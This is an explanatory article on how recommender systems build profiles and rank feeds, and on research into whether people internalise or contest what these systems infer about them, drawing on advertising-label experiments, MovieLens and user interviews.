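# Why people accept what recommender systems infer about them, and how far they can contest it

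## How a recommender draws conclusions about a person

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. These systems fill the home screens of YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify, sort the posts on Facebook and X, and suggest products on Amazon. They exist because these services hold far more material than anyone could look through.

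To predict how a person will respond, a recommender has to draw conclusions about them. An inference here is a conclusion about a person that the system derives from data and that the person never stated. A profile is the set of inferences and signals the system stores about one person. Many users accept what a recommender infers about them, and some come to describe themselves in its terms. People disagree about why, and about how much a user can do when an inference is wrong.

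Companies guard the details of their recommenders, but the broad design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same design on all the big platforms. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes parts of its code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quoted the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who called the code "redacted" and said that nobody could really audit X with it. In August 2026 X released a good deal more, including the weights that its ranking gives to different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cited TechCrunch.

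### One user, one feed

Suppose Ruth opens a social media app. Almost anything she does there can serve as a signal. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as following a cookery channel, "liking" a photo, or pressing "Not interested" on a video. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as evidence of interest, such as how long she watches something or how quickly she skips it. On most social networks, a new user begins with explicit signals by choosing friends or accounts to follow. TikTok's main feed starts from implicit signals instead (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*), and the company advises anyone who wants a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

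Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth skips a cake-decorating clip and then stops for twelve seconds on a video of a man swinging a kettlebell. As part of a philosophical argument about authenticity in *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) lists six ways to describe such a stop. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Ruth may enjoy such videos and want more of them. She may have no preference between the two clips, and the kettlebell just caught her eye. It may have caught her eye even though she thinks such videos are a waste of time and would have preferred the cake clip, or would have preferred neither. She may have been talking to the passenger beside her instead of watching. Or she may have hated the video and kept watching anyway.

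More data solves part of this problem. Interruptions happen more or less at random, so their effect should average out over several hundred videos. The effect of hate-watching won't, because the same sort of video provokes it each time.

Ruth's own history is only part of the evidence. In effect, the system predicts her response to a video from how people similar to her, including people she has never met, responded to similar videos. Brown likens this to an actuary pricing a young driver's insurance from other young drivers' accidents. Age, language, location and social connections can all make two users count as similar, though what they have done on the platform usually matters most.

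When Ruth opens the app, the recommender selects items in stages. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, generally once for all users. Millions of items may remain, or even billions according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), which is too many to examine closely. A quick, rough method therefore picks out candidates that Ruth might care about, about 500 in the pipeline that Thorburn and colleagues describe. A model that needs more computation then scores each candidate, and the software sorts them by score.

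The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. If the top six videos all show kettlebells, re-ranking pushes some of them down. X does something similar when several posts are by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, the second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 per cent. On the same reading, X gathers a few thousand candidates per request and shows 35.

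### Scoring two posts

The scoring stage turns conclusions about Ruth into an order. The model does not produce one overall judgement of relevance. It predicts each kind of response separately, so that on X, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains, a like, a reply and a repost each get their own probability. The platform then multiplies every prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Brown reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

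Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that Ruth will press "like" if she sees the post. Dwell time is the time she spends looking at it. The three subtracted terms concern the post itself and serve as quality control. The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time. The table uses minutes, since in seconds the dwell term would far outweigh everything else. It compares a photo of her cousin's new baby, which Ruth will probably like and scroll past in three seconds, with another kettlebell video, which she probably won't like but may watch for thirty seconds. All the predictions are invented.

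| Term | Baby photo | Kettlebell video |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Share | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 4 × 0.50 = 2.00 |
| Fake account | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | 0 | −10 × 0.05 = −0.50 |
| Total | 1.05 | 1.68 |

The kettlebell post ranks above the baby post, even after a penalty for looking a little like clickbait. Nearly all of its score comes from the half minute Ruth will probably spend on it. With these weights, fifteen seconds of expected viewing add as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen.

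The platform chooses the weights and could choose others. By the blogger's reading, X in August 2026 gave a like a weight of 0.5 and each second of predicted viewing 0.004, so a like predicted with certainty counted as much as 125 seconds of predicted viewing. If only those two weights are applied to Ruth's posts, the baby post ranks first, 0.312 to 0.145. The order is reversed, although the predictions about her are the same. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, predicted dwell seemed to be missing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* approved of the omission, arguing that rewarding pauses promotes trashy material that people can't help staring at.

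Any figure also goes out of date quickly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X's published reply weight had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0 by August 2026. Mick, an X user who reads each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like was 0.708 by December.

The August code gave a report to the moderators a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. People who divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A post's score in Ruth's feed depends largely on guesses about Ruth.

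Her pauses can still affect what she is shown, even if viewing time has a low weight. The weights apply to predictions of what she will do next, and the system uses her past behaviour to make those predictions. A long look at one kettlebell may well raise the predicted chance that she will "like" another.

### Three kinds of inference

Some inferences are stated categories, which are labels in ordinary words such as "interested in fitness". Ruth can read such a label and agree or disagree with it. An editable interest profile is a list of these labels that the user can add to or remove from.

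Other inferences concern personal attributes such as age, health, politics and sexuality. Unlike interests, these are usually plain facts about Ruth that don't depend on what she watches. A system can infer them without anyone intending it to. In 2018 Black users of Netflix complained that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Brown treats this as a side effect of software that searched for whatever patterns predicted viewing, some of which correlated with race.

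The recommendations themselves can then reveal the attribute. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) inferred attributes such as age, gender and occupation from the lists of items that a recommender had produced for people. In the set-up with the least data, the analyst has only those lists and the known attributes of some other users. The main accuracies reported for the full method were about 76 and 65 per cent. That is high enough to worry people who want to keep such attributes private, but it still means wrong answers for roughly one person in four or one in three.

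In a common design, which Zhang and Liu describe, the system gives every user and every item a vector, which is a list of numbers. All the vectors are the same length. To estimate how well an item suits a user, the system multiplies their two vectors position by position and adds up the products. With only three numbers each (real systems use many more), Ruth's vector might be (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and the kettlebell video's (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The products are 0.72, −0.03 and 0.20, which add up to 0.89, a good match. A chess video with the vector (−0.2, 0.7, 0.1) scores −0.32.

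Nobody decides what the 0.8 stands for. Training adjusts all the numbers until the sums fit what users did. In the simplest version of the method, the separate positions in a vector have no fixed meaning, because rotating every user's and every item's vector in the same way changes the numbers but leaves all the predictions the same. A classifier may still be able to extract an attribute such as gender from the vectors, but Ruth would find no statement in hers that she could deny.

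Most of what a modern recommender holds about a person probably takes this numerical form. The raw data are seconds, skips and taps rather than words. Twitter's 2023 ranking model used several thousand features (pieces of information about the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement) for each candidate post. Thorburn and colleagues write that such models have one objective, which is predictive accuracy. A label such as "interested in fitness" serves that objective poorly because it lumps kettlebells together with yoga and marathon running. The groupings that predict best may have no name. In an example Brown borrows from earlier work in ethics, a recent purchase of a novelty sweater may be more informative about a group of users than their age or gender. A platform needs words mainly when a person has to read the result, as when an advertiser picks an audience.

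### Accepting an inference and disputing one

Acceptance means treating an inference as true of oneself, or following the recommendation built on it. Ruth accepts an inference when she sees a third kettlebell video, thinks "fair enough", and watches it. Internalisation goes further, because she changes her view of herself, or her tastes, to fit the inference. If by spring Ruth is telling colleagues that she is a gym person, and only her feed has changed since autumn, she has internalised it. People often accept inferences without internalising them, as when they watch whatever comes up next all evening and don't see themselves any differently afterwards.

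Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations contributed to a change in how House saw herself, but we can't tell from her account, given afterwards, whether they changed her desires or only drew her attention to them.

It is also unclear what House accepted. She concluded from a run of titles that she was bisexual, but neither company had told her so, and the system may have held nothing that corresponded to that conclusion. Brown imagines a man who takes the LGBTQ+ posts in his feed as a sign of how he behaves online, when the software may have chosen them based only on his neighbourhood. When the inference is a vector, the user has to put it into words and may misinterpret it.

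When Ruth disagrees with an inference, she usually has a control, which is a setting or button that changes later recommendations without requiring the platform to answer her. One example is "Not interested" on TikTok. Kaplan and colleagues note that users reach it through the "Share" menu or by holding down on the video, and that many may not know it exists. If Ruth presses it, she may then see fewer kettlebells, but the platform doesn't tell her what it had inferred about her or whether that inference has changed.

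To contest an inference is to dispute it with someone who must consider the dispute, answer it and correct any error. For example, when Ruth reports a card payment she never made, her bank has to investigate, reply, and refund her if she is right. The equivalent for her feed would be to write, "You have me down as trying to lose weight, and I am not," and get an answer from somebody who had checked. A control can work well without giving her any such process.

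There are two main views of why people accept what recommenders infer about them. One is that recommendations change how people see themselves. For example, Ruth comes to think of herself as a gym person because she keeps getting gym videos. The other is that recommendations mostly reflect tastes people already have, so Ruth accepts the kettlebell recommendations because she liked that sort of thing before any software registered it. The views differ on whether people accept inferences because they are accurate, and on what could show that an inference about taste is wrong if the feed may have helped make it true. They also give different reasons to care whether Ruth can contest an inference.

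## The case that recommendations change how people see themselves

This view draws on two ideas from social psychology that long predate recommender systems. One is self-perception theory, which the American psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the late 1960s. Bem argued that when people's feelings are weak or mixed, they work out what they like from what they do, much as someone watching them would. For example, a woman who has never thought about whether she enjoys gardening may remember that she has spent every weekend since April in the garden and decide that she does.

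Recommenders influence what people do, so they also affect the evidence people have about themselves. Suppose the app shows Ruth forty kettlebell videos in a month and she watches most of them. When she asks herself why, the obvious answer is that she is interested in fitness, and she may forget how much the app had to do with it. Brown makes the related philosophical point that if our past decisions and actions are essential to who we are, then the recommendations that influenced those decisions helped to make us who we are.

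The other idea is social labelling, which holds that people tend to act in line with what others have told them they are. *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) tested this in a field experiment. The experimenters told some people who had just given to a charity that they were charitable, and told some who had refused that they were uncharitable. Later a canvasser asked everyone, labelled or not, to give to a second charity. Labelled givers gave more than unlabelled givers, and labelled refusers gave less than unlabelled refusers. Each comparison was between people who had responded the same way to the first request, so the label seems to have made the difference.

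*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) reviews experiments in which people presented themselves online as having some trait, such as extraversion, and then received feedback on how they had come across. Afterwards, they tended to see themselves as having the trait, especially when the feedback confirmed it. This happened to some degree whether a person or a computer gave the feedback.

### From an advertisement to a self-image

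Recommenders rarely call anyone charitable or extraverted, but Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed in *An Audience of One* that what people are shown can be enough to suggest such traits to them. They studied behavioural targeting, in which an advertiser chooses ads for a person based on what that person has searched for, clicked on or bought. Such an ad can act as an implied social label, which is a message about what kind of person someone is that the person infers from the choice of ad.

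An ad for a gym could change how Ruth sees herself if she believes it was shown to her because of her own behaviour. She would learn nothing about herself from the same ad on a bus shelter. She then reads the ad as a judgement that she is the sporty type, and compares this with what she remembers. She did look up gym prices in January, so the judgement seems plausible, and she starts to see herself as a little sportier. Because of this, she may join the gym, and she may also do other things that a sporty person would do, such as cycling to work.

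People do read ads as judgements. Morgan, in *Behind the label*, describes users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat who were upset that a BMW ad had not reached them. According to the Financial Times, they complained of "the humiliation of having their data mined and then ignored". People also look for reasons a judgement might be right. Petro cites research in which people looked through the interests Google or Facebook had assigned to them. They often attributed a surprising interest to something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it.

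But people can recognise how a system has labelled them and still reject the label. In *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self*, Cadelo (2026) quotes Rikke, a 54-year-old woman who kept getting ads about retirement savings. She understood that the system had classed her as old, and she was very offended. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, the marketing professor Wayne Hoyer found that people are also less likely to buy when personalised ads become too intrusive.

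### Testing the idea

Summers and colleagues ran four studies. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one in which 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites they chose themselves. They all then saw the same ad for an invented restaurant called Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on demographics such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. They then showed everyone a discount coupon for the restaurant and asked how likely they were to buy it.

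Everyone saw the same ad, so any difference between the groups came from the explanation or from chance. Marsden reports in *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* that students who thought their browsing had prompted the ad averaged 4.18 on likelihood of buying, against 3.56 for those given no explanation. The 17 per cent in the title refers to this 0.62-point difference. The demographic group averaged 3.39, which was not reliably different from the score with no explanation.

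The students who heard about their browsing were also more likely to say that the ad suggested they had "sophisticated food preferences". This shows that they noticed the label, though they may not have believed it. But in an article for The Conversation, Summers, Smith and Reczek report that people in their studies who thought an ad was behaviourally targeted did feel more sophisticated, or more "green" if the ad was for an eco-friendly product.

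The green experiment is the more interesting of the two because its effects went beyond the product. People who thought they were shown the ad because of their behaviour were more interested both in buying the product and in giving money to an environmental charity. A change in how people saw themselves would explain both effects. If the caption had only made the product more attractive, it's hard to see why people would have been more interested in donating.

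Summers and colleagues give that explanation themselves. It requires the caption to change self-perception, and self-perception to then change behaviour. Psychologists usually check such a chain with a mediation test, which checks whether the link between the caption and the behaviour shrinks once they take self-perception into account. Summers and colleagues conclude that the caption did change behaviour through self-perception. But a mediation test can't settle this, because researchers control the caption and only measure self-perception. Something else that the caption changed at the same time could have changed the behaviour.

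Marsden, a psychologist, suggests that priming could explain the effect instead of labelling. A caption about your online activity reminds you of that activity, and the reminder alone may make you more inclined to do similar things, even if you form no view of what the advertiser thinks of you. Marsden concedes that labelling might explain why the demographic caption had no effect, since targeting by age and gender describes a group rather than an individual. But priming can explain that too, because a caption about age and gender doesn't remind people of anything they have done. Separating the two explanations would take a different experiment, perhaps one that reminded people of their browsing but told them that the ad had nothing to do with it.

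### What the label has to fit

The restaurant experiment shows that the effect depends on people thinking the targeting came from their behaviour. The targeting must also be "at least moderately accurate", as Summers and colleagues put it. In one of the experiments, ads for outdoor products had no effect on the self-image or behaviour of people with no interest in the outdoors. In The Conversation, they give the example of someone who searches for fast food and how to microwave dinner. An ad for an expensive restaurant won't make that person feel like a gourmet, and they will probably dismiss it as irrelevant.

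This counts against the more alarming versions of the view, in which a platform could persuade anyone that they are anything. The more modest version is that a platform can push people further in a direction they already lean. In Reczek's example, as Ohio State University reports it, someone who hikes occasionally sees a targeted ad for hiking boots, feels more outdoorsy and becomes more likely to buy the boots.

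The ad may have done more than point out that such a person was already outdoorsy, because most people have many slight tendencies. Ruth has some interest in fitness, some in cake decorating, and a chess set she means to use again. A label for any of these would be moderately accurate. If the app keeps showing her kettlebells, and she comes to see herself as a gym person when she could equally have become a chess person, the app has influenced which of her tendencies grew, even though it told her nothing false.

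### Unflattering labels

Summers and colleagues tested labels that most people would welcome. Petro's master's thesis tested less welcome ones, the kind implied by ads for weight-loss products or wrinkle cream, and is also a fairly close check on the original finding. Students sent in their Instagram data, supposedly so that a new system could choose ads for them. Petro deleted the data straight away. The students then saw three ads. Some were told that the system had matched the ads to their data, and others that it had failed to read their data and was choosing at random. The last ad was for ClassPass, an app for booking fitness classes, and had either a friendly caption or one that began "Being at home all day is no excuse to be lazy!" The students then rated their own appearance on a scale from 1 to 4.

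| Caption | Students who heard the ad was matched to them | Students who heard it was random |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Rude | 2.01 | 2.62 |

A further group who saw no ads averaged 2.35.

With the rude caption, students who heard that the ad was for them rated their looks 0.61 lower than students who heard it was random. That is about 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect for this sort of experiment. The friendly caption made almost no difference, which doesn't fit the findings of Summers and colleagues.

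The evidence for the large effect is weak. Petro studied 120 students in five groups, so each average comes from about 24 people. None of the groups who saw ads differed reliably from the group who saw none. Nearly half of the gap comes from the students told that the rude ad was random, who rated their own looks higher than any other group did, for unclear reasons. The deception also seems to have failed in the most important comparison, because students told that the rude ad was matched to them found it no more personalised than students told it was random. Petro suggests that people may prefer to treat an insulting ad as a malfunction, and regards this part of the analysis as exploratory.

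People change their self-image more when they think others can observe them, so Petro also tested whether labels work because personalised ads make people feel watched. Students who found the ad more personalised did feel that others would associate them with it, but that feeling did not predict how they rated their looks.

Eby, Carrico and Truelove (2019), in *The influence of environmental identity labeling on the uptake of pro-environmental behaviors*, found a similar lopsidedness when they stated the label outright. Telling people that their consumer behaviour was green had no effect on donations to an environmental charity, but telling them that their preferences were "not green" made them less likely to donate. The first result fits poorly with the green experiment of Summers and colleagues, in which a favourable label increased interest in donating. Republicans were an exception and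 gave more after a green label. Perhaps the label was new information to them, whereas many Democrats already thought of themselves as green.

Unflattering labels may not reach everyone equally. Researchers at the University of Utah changed one word in an ad, from "responsible" to "irresponsible", and found that ads with such negative descriptions were more likely to go to women. In a 2018 study on gender, summarised by Petro, French gave women career recommendations based on their whole Facebook history, and the recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves.

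French's study is closer to an ordinary recommender than the advertising experiments are. In those experiments, the label usually referred to something the participants had done a few minutes earlier. A recommendation based on years of Facebook activity doesn't refer to any particular action, so the women had to work out for themselves what about them had prompted it. The change was greatest in those who attributed the recommendation to their own interests, values or identity, and smaller in those who attributed it to the system or to chance. Petro looked for the same pattern among the Instagram students and didn't find it.

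### Tastes and beliefs

People can also adjust their tastes to fit an inference, and here the experiments are more consistent. Many services display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this film four stars". In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) had people rate films a second time. People mostly stuck to their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one they moved towards it, even if it was inaccurate. They could still tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

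Perhaps they had half forgotten the films and used the prediction to fill the gap. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, dealt with this by asking for ratings straight after people had watched a television programme. In research of this kind, the experimenters secretly raise or lower the prediction that people see and then calculate

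rating drift = the rating the viewer gives − the rating the system really predicted

In an invented example, a system predicts that Ruth will give a programme three stars, and her drift is the difference between her actual rating and that prediction. If she is shown "four stars" and gives it 3.4, her drift is 0.4. If she is shown "two stars" and gives it 2.6, her drift is −0.4. Adomavicius and colleagues found that viewers drifted towards the rating they were shown, and that the drift grew linearly with the distortion, which is the gap between the rating shown and the real prediction. The drift also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. This suggests that they treated the number as information about the programme, because a number that had merely stuck in their heads would have affected their ratings just as much if they thought the system was unreliable.

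Some of the effect is probably in the number people reported rather than in how much they enjoyed the programme. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that the bias shrank when they displayed the prediction as a graphic instead of a numeral, though no display they tried removed it. They also found that the bias came partly from people seeing the prediction and giving their own rating on matching scales. But the effect does not seem limited to ratings. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on the same line of research, reports that recommendations also shifted how much people would pay.

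The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't host them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues followed more than 1,000 MovieLens users for six months. They randomly divided the 750 films that the system rated most highly for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but the researchers asked the user about them in surveys, which brought the films to mind. They left the third group alone as a control.

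Users watched about 1.2 per cent of the control films, 1.4 per cent of the films they were asked about in a survey, and 3 per cent of the films recommended to them. Recommendations had a much larger effect than survey questions, so they didn't work mainly by reminding people of films they would have chosen anyway.

Aridor and colleagues think the difference comes from beliefs. They asked users how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. In the model behind the experiment, users combine their own expectation with the platform's prediction, and the less sure they are, the more weight the prediction gets. With beliefs of the bell-curve type that the model assumes, the standard rule is

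new expectation = old expectation + u/(u + e) × (prediction − old expectation)

where *u* is the variance of the user's own belief and *e* is the variance of the error the user expects in the prediction. Suppose Ruth expects three stars, the site predicts four, and *e* is 1. If she is very unsure, with *u* also at 1, her expectation rises to 3.5. If she has read three reviews and *u* is only 0.1, it rises to about 3.09. The users behaved in roughly this way. When they were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also sent them off to find out more. The chance of visiting a film's details page rose by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2 per cent, while the survey question alone had no effect on it. The measured change in beliefs is probably too small, because the researchers couldn't ask for a fresh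 expectation from anyone whom the recommendation had already persuaded to watch the film.

These beliefs about films are also partly beliefs about oneself, since how much someone will like a film depends on their taste as well as on the film. If a recommendation for a western had led users to think "apparently I like westerns", it should have changed what they expected from other westerns. Aridor and colleagues looked for this effect and saw no sign of it. Watching a film, however, did seem to change what people expected from similar films. This fits Bem's theory better than it fits labelling. On MovieLens, at least, recommendations seem to have taught people about their taste only by getting them to watch something.

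### The profile and the life story

An experiment of this kind can detect a change in a rating, but people's views of themselves are more than a collection of ratings. Cadelo starts from the philosophical theory of narrative identity, which holds that people make sense of their lives by telling them as stories. They choose which events matter, explain how one led to another, and revise the story as things turn out. A recommender's profile instead links events in a person's life by correlation and fills the gaps with what similar people have done.

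Cadelo's example is a gap in employment. The person may have had good reasons for it and can explain it by what came before and what it led to, but in a statistical profile it's just an empty period. Similarly, Ruth might say that she gave up running for a year because her mother was ill, while the app only has a record that she stopped watching running videos that year.

To explain why what the app has on Ruth should matter to her, Cadelo draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that we work out who we are in dialogue with other people, and sometimes in a struggle against what they think of us. Someone may think of himself as a writer while his family refuses to, because he has never published anything. Cadelo thinks that recommenders now play a role like the family's. They can support a person's story about themselves, or correct it, as when a fitness tracker shows someone that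 they exercise less than they believed. They can also undermine it. The unpublished writer can argue with his family and may change their minds, but users mostly can't see how a recommender reached its conclusions, and may trust the result more than their own judgement because a machine calculated it.

Cadelo's argument identifies an effect that the experiments miss. Rikke didn't accept that she was old, so a questionnaire about self-image might have shown no change, yet the label clearly affected her. But the argument is philosophical, and Cadelo doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It also assumes that the profile gives people a rival account of their lives, when they usually see only a list of videos, and Ruth has to supply most of the story herself. Cadelo's worry that profiles fix people in their past seems overstated too, at least for feeds that respond quickly to new behaviour.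 *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) makes broader claims, including that recommenders compress human identity into "quantifiable metrics" and may limit personal growth, but it also doesn't test whether users' views of themselves have changed.

### How large the change is, and how long it lasts

Psychologists distinguish between a fairly stable core self-concept and a working self-concept, which is whatever a person has in mind about themselves at the moment. Petro points out that studies of changing self-views typically measure the working kind. In the restaurant experiment, the coupon came straight after the ad, and in Petro's own experiment, students rated their looks within a single questionnaire. Neither result shows whether anyone felt different the following week.

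Defenders of the view can reply that real users see more than one ad. Petro suggests that if someone keeps getting messages that they are out of shape, they will think of themselves that way more and more readily, until even an ordinary fitness ad triggers the thought. This prediction is reasonable, and the forty kettlebell videos in Ruth's month would be a fair test of it. But repetition could just as well make the effect fade, as people learn to ignore most ads. The MovieLens experiment lasted six months, but it measured what people thought of films, not of themselves.

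The reliance on students is another weakness, and it probably makes the effect look larger than it is. In The Conversation, Summers, Smith and Reczek write that older consumers tend to find behavioural targeting intrusive, while most of the college students they teach think it's great. People who welcome targeting are presumably readier to accept what it implies. Petro's sample may be even more receptive, because only 145 of the 298 students in the first stage were willing to hand over their Instagram data.

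The effect seen with targeted advertisements may also occur with feeds. It depends on people knowing that the targeting reflects their behaviour. This was a serious restriction in 2016, when advertisers marked such ads with a small blue triangle that surveys found few people understood. A feed titled "For You" is harder to misunderstand. *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds*, written for The Conversation by one of the researchers, describes interviews with teenagers aged 13 to 17 who took their personalised feeds to be a reliable mirror image of themselves. However, a feed contains hundreds of items, and any single one may be there because of a friend, a trend or chance. The interviews also don't show whether the feeds changed the teenagers or only reflected what they were already like.

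The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from long experiments on feeds. In late 2020, researchers working with Meta switched a large group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that this greatly changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on political polarisation or other key political attitudes. If removing the ranking formula for three months changes attitudes so little, there is reason to doubt that one ad has much effect.

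However, taking a recommender away from people who have used it for years is a poor way to find out how it affected them. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards more conservative opinions on several issues. People who moved the other way did not shift back, apparently because they kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

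Even then, neither switch significantly changed which party people said they supported, though they had changed some of their opinions. Party loyalty is probably harder to change than most self-descriptions, since most people who support a party are sure that they do, and both Bem's theory and the MovieLens results suggest that people change most when they are unsure. Ruth has never had a settled view on whether she is a gym person, so her feed may be more likely to influence how she sees herself in that respect.

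## The case that recommendations show people what they already like

If feeds mostly reflect existing tastes, then Ruth was already a gym person before she called herself one in the spring. On this view, people accept inferences because they recognise themselves in them. When an inference doesn't fit, they ignore it or try to correct the system. That would explain why Summers and colleagues found that a targeted ad affects people only if it is at least moderately accurate.

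Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which are good for learning how people interpret their feeds but much worse for establishing cause and effect.

### What people recognise

For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 active TikTok users who were students at two community colleges and a private university in California. They asked 32 open-ended questions, including what the algorithm would be like if it were a person. One man compared it to the Pokémon that "just turns into you".

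Most of the students, especially the heavy users, believed that TikTok had learnt who they were from what they did in the app. They wanted a feed to cover all their interests, and weren't much impressed if it got only one right. One woman listed education, pets, theatre and horse videos among her interests, and was pleased that TikTok blended them into a single page. Another preferred TikTok to Instagram's Explore page, where clicking on one kind of post brought her a lot more of the same.

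They also wanted the feed to keep up with them. One student had been a keen Disney fan at 16, and Instagram kept showing her Disney posts no matter how many other things she "liked". She got sick of them and used the page less and less. Her story is some of the better evidence for this view. If repeated recommendations could easily shape anyone's taste, the posts should have kept her a fan, but instead she noticed that the page was out of date. However, she had already made up her mind about Disney, and the MovieLens experiment suggested that recommendations influence people most when they are unsure.

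In another case, a Mexican student who had found Spanish very hard to learn started getting TikTok videos about "no sabo kids", a nickname for young people like her who don't speak the language. She was happy to see how many others loved being Mexican and couldn't speak Spanish either. TikTok didn't cause her trouble with Spanish, so the feed must have reflected something already true of her. Her reaction also suggests that people may accept recommendations for a sense of company, which has little to do with learning about themselves. Several students who hardly ever posted or commented still felt connected to strangers who shared one trait with them.

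Gandini, Gerosa and colleagues (2023), in *Subjectivity and algorithmic imaginaries*, heard something similar in six focus groups about news and social media with 33 people in Milan. They asked everyone to draw an algorithm. One participant drew a mirror, because the algorithm "is my double self", and said it knew them well because they were the one feeding it. The same person also drew a magnifying glass, because the algorithm enlarges very small topics. The magnifying glass supports this view less well, since a feed can exaggerate a real taste.

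### Working to make the feed fit

Many people correct what a feed implies about them, which they would have no reason to do if they simply believed it. Almost all of the students in California understood that their everyday use of TikTok shaped what it showed them, and some shaped it deliberately. A white participant who noticed that most of the people in her feed were white began "liking" videos by Black creators to change that.

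*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) examined such efforts in more detail through interviews with 34 active users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Twenty-one had pressed "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence the feed, and 19 had searched for something new for the same reason. One talked loudly about certain topics near the phone in the hope that the app was listening.

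Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, meaning ordinary actions, such as swiping or lingering, that a user takes on purpose to signal something to the system. The recommender may well treat a deliberate swipe the same as one made out of boredom. Some users prefer this indirect approach. One swiped past posts she didn't want instead of pressing "Not interested", because she thought that if many people pressed it, the posts might not reach those who needed them.

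The table shows what participants were trying to achieve. Each person counts once for every pairing of a behaviour with an aim.

| Aim | Intentional implicit feedback | Explicit signals |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant posts | 18 | 14 |
| More varied posts | 24 | 5 |
| Fewer inappropriate posts | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

The second row does not fit well with the simplest version of the view. Eighteen of the 34 wanted a feed less closely modelled on what they had already liked. One spoke of "browsing fatigue", and another complained that the platform was "deliberately trying to please you". A supporter can reply that wanting variety is itself a taste, and that the recommender had missed it. That seems fair, but it means that people's existing tastes include more than the topics they tend to watch.

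Three participants had switched personalisation off because they worried about privacy or getting addicted. All three switched it back on after finding the other feed much less relevant. This is about as close as the interviews come to a test of whether people prefer a feed based on inferences about them, since these participants had tried both.

Other users object to what they think a feed assumes about a whole group. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States about their folk theories, or informal ideas of how a system works. Some believed that TikTok sorts people by social identities such as race and suppresses some of those identities, which the researchers call the Identity Strainer Theory. In response, they changed whom they followed and what they shared, both to make their own feeds fit who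 they were and in the hope of influencing what other people saw.

The people interviewed may have been wrong about TikTok, because the interviews collected their beliefs about the ranking and didn't examine the ranking itself. Their resistance is informative either way, because people can only object to the identity a feed seems to assign them if they have an idea of themselves that didn't come from the feed, or at least not from that part of it.

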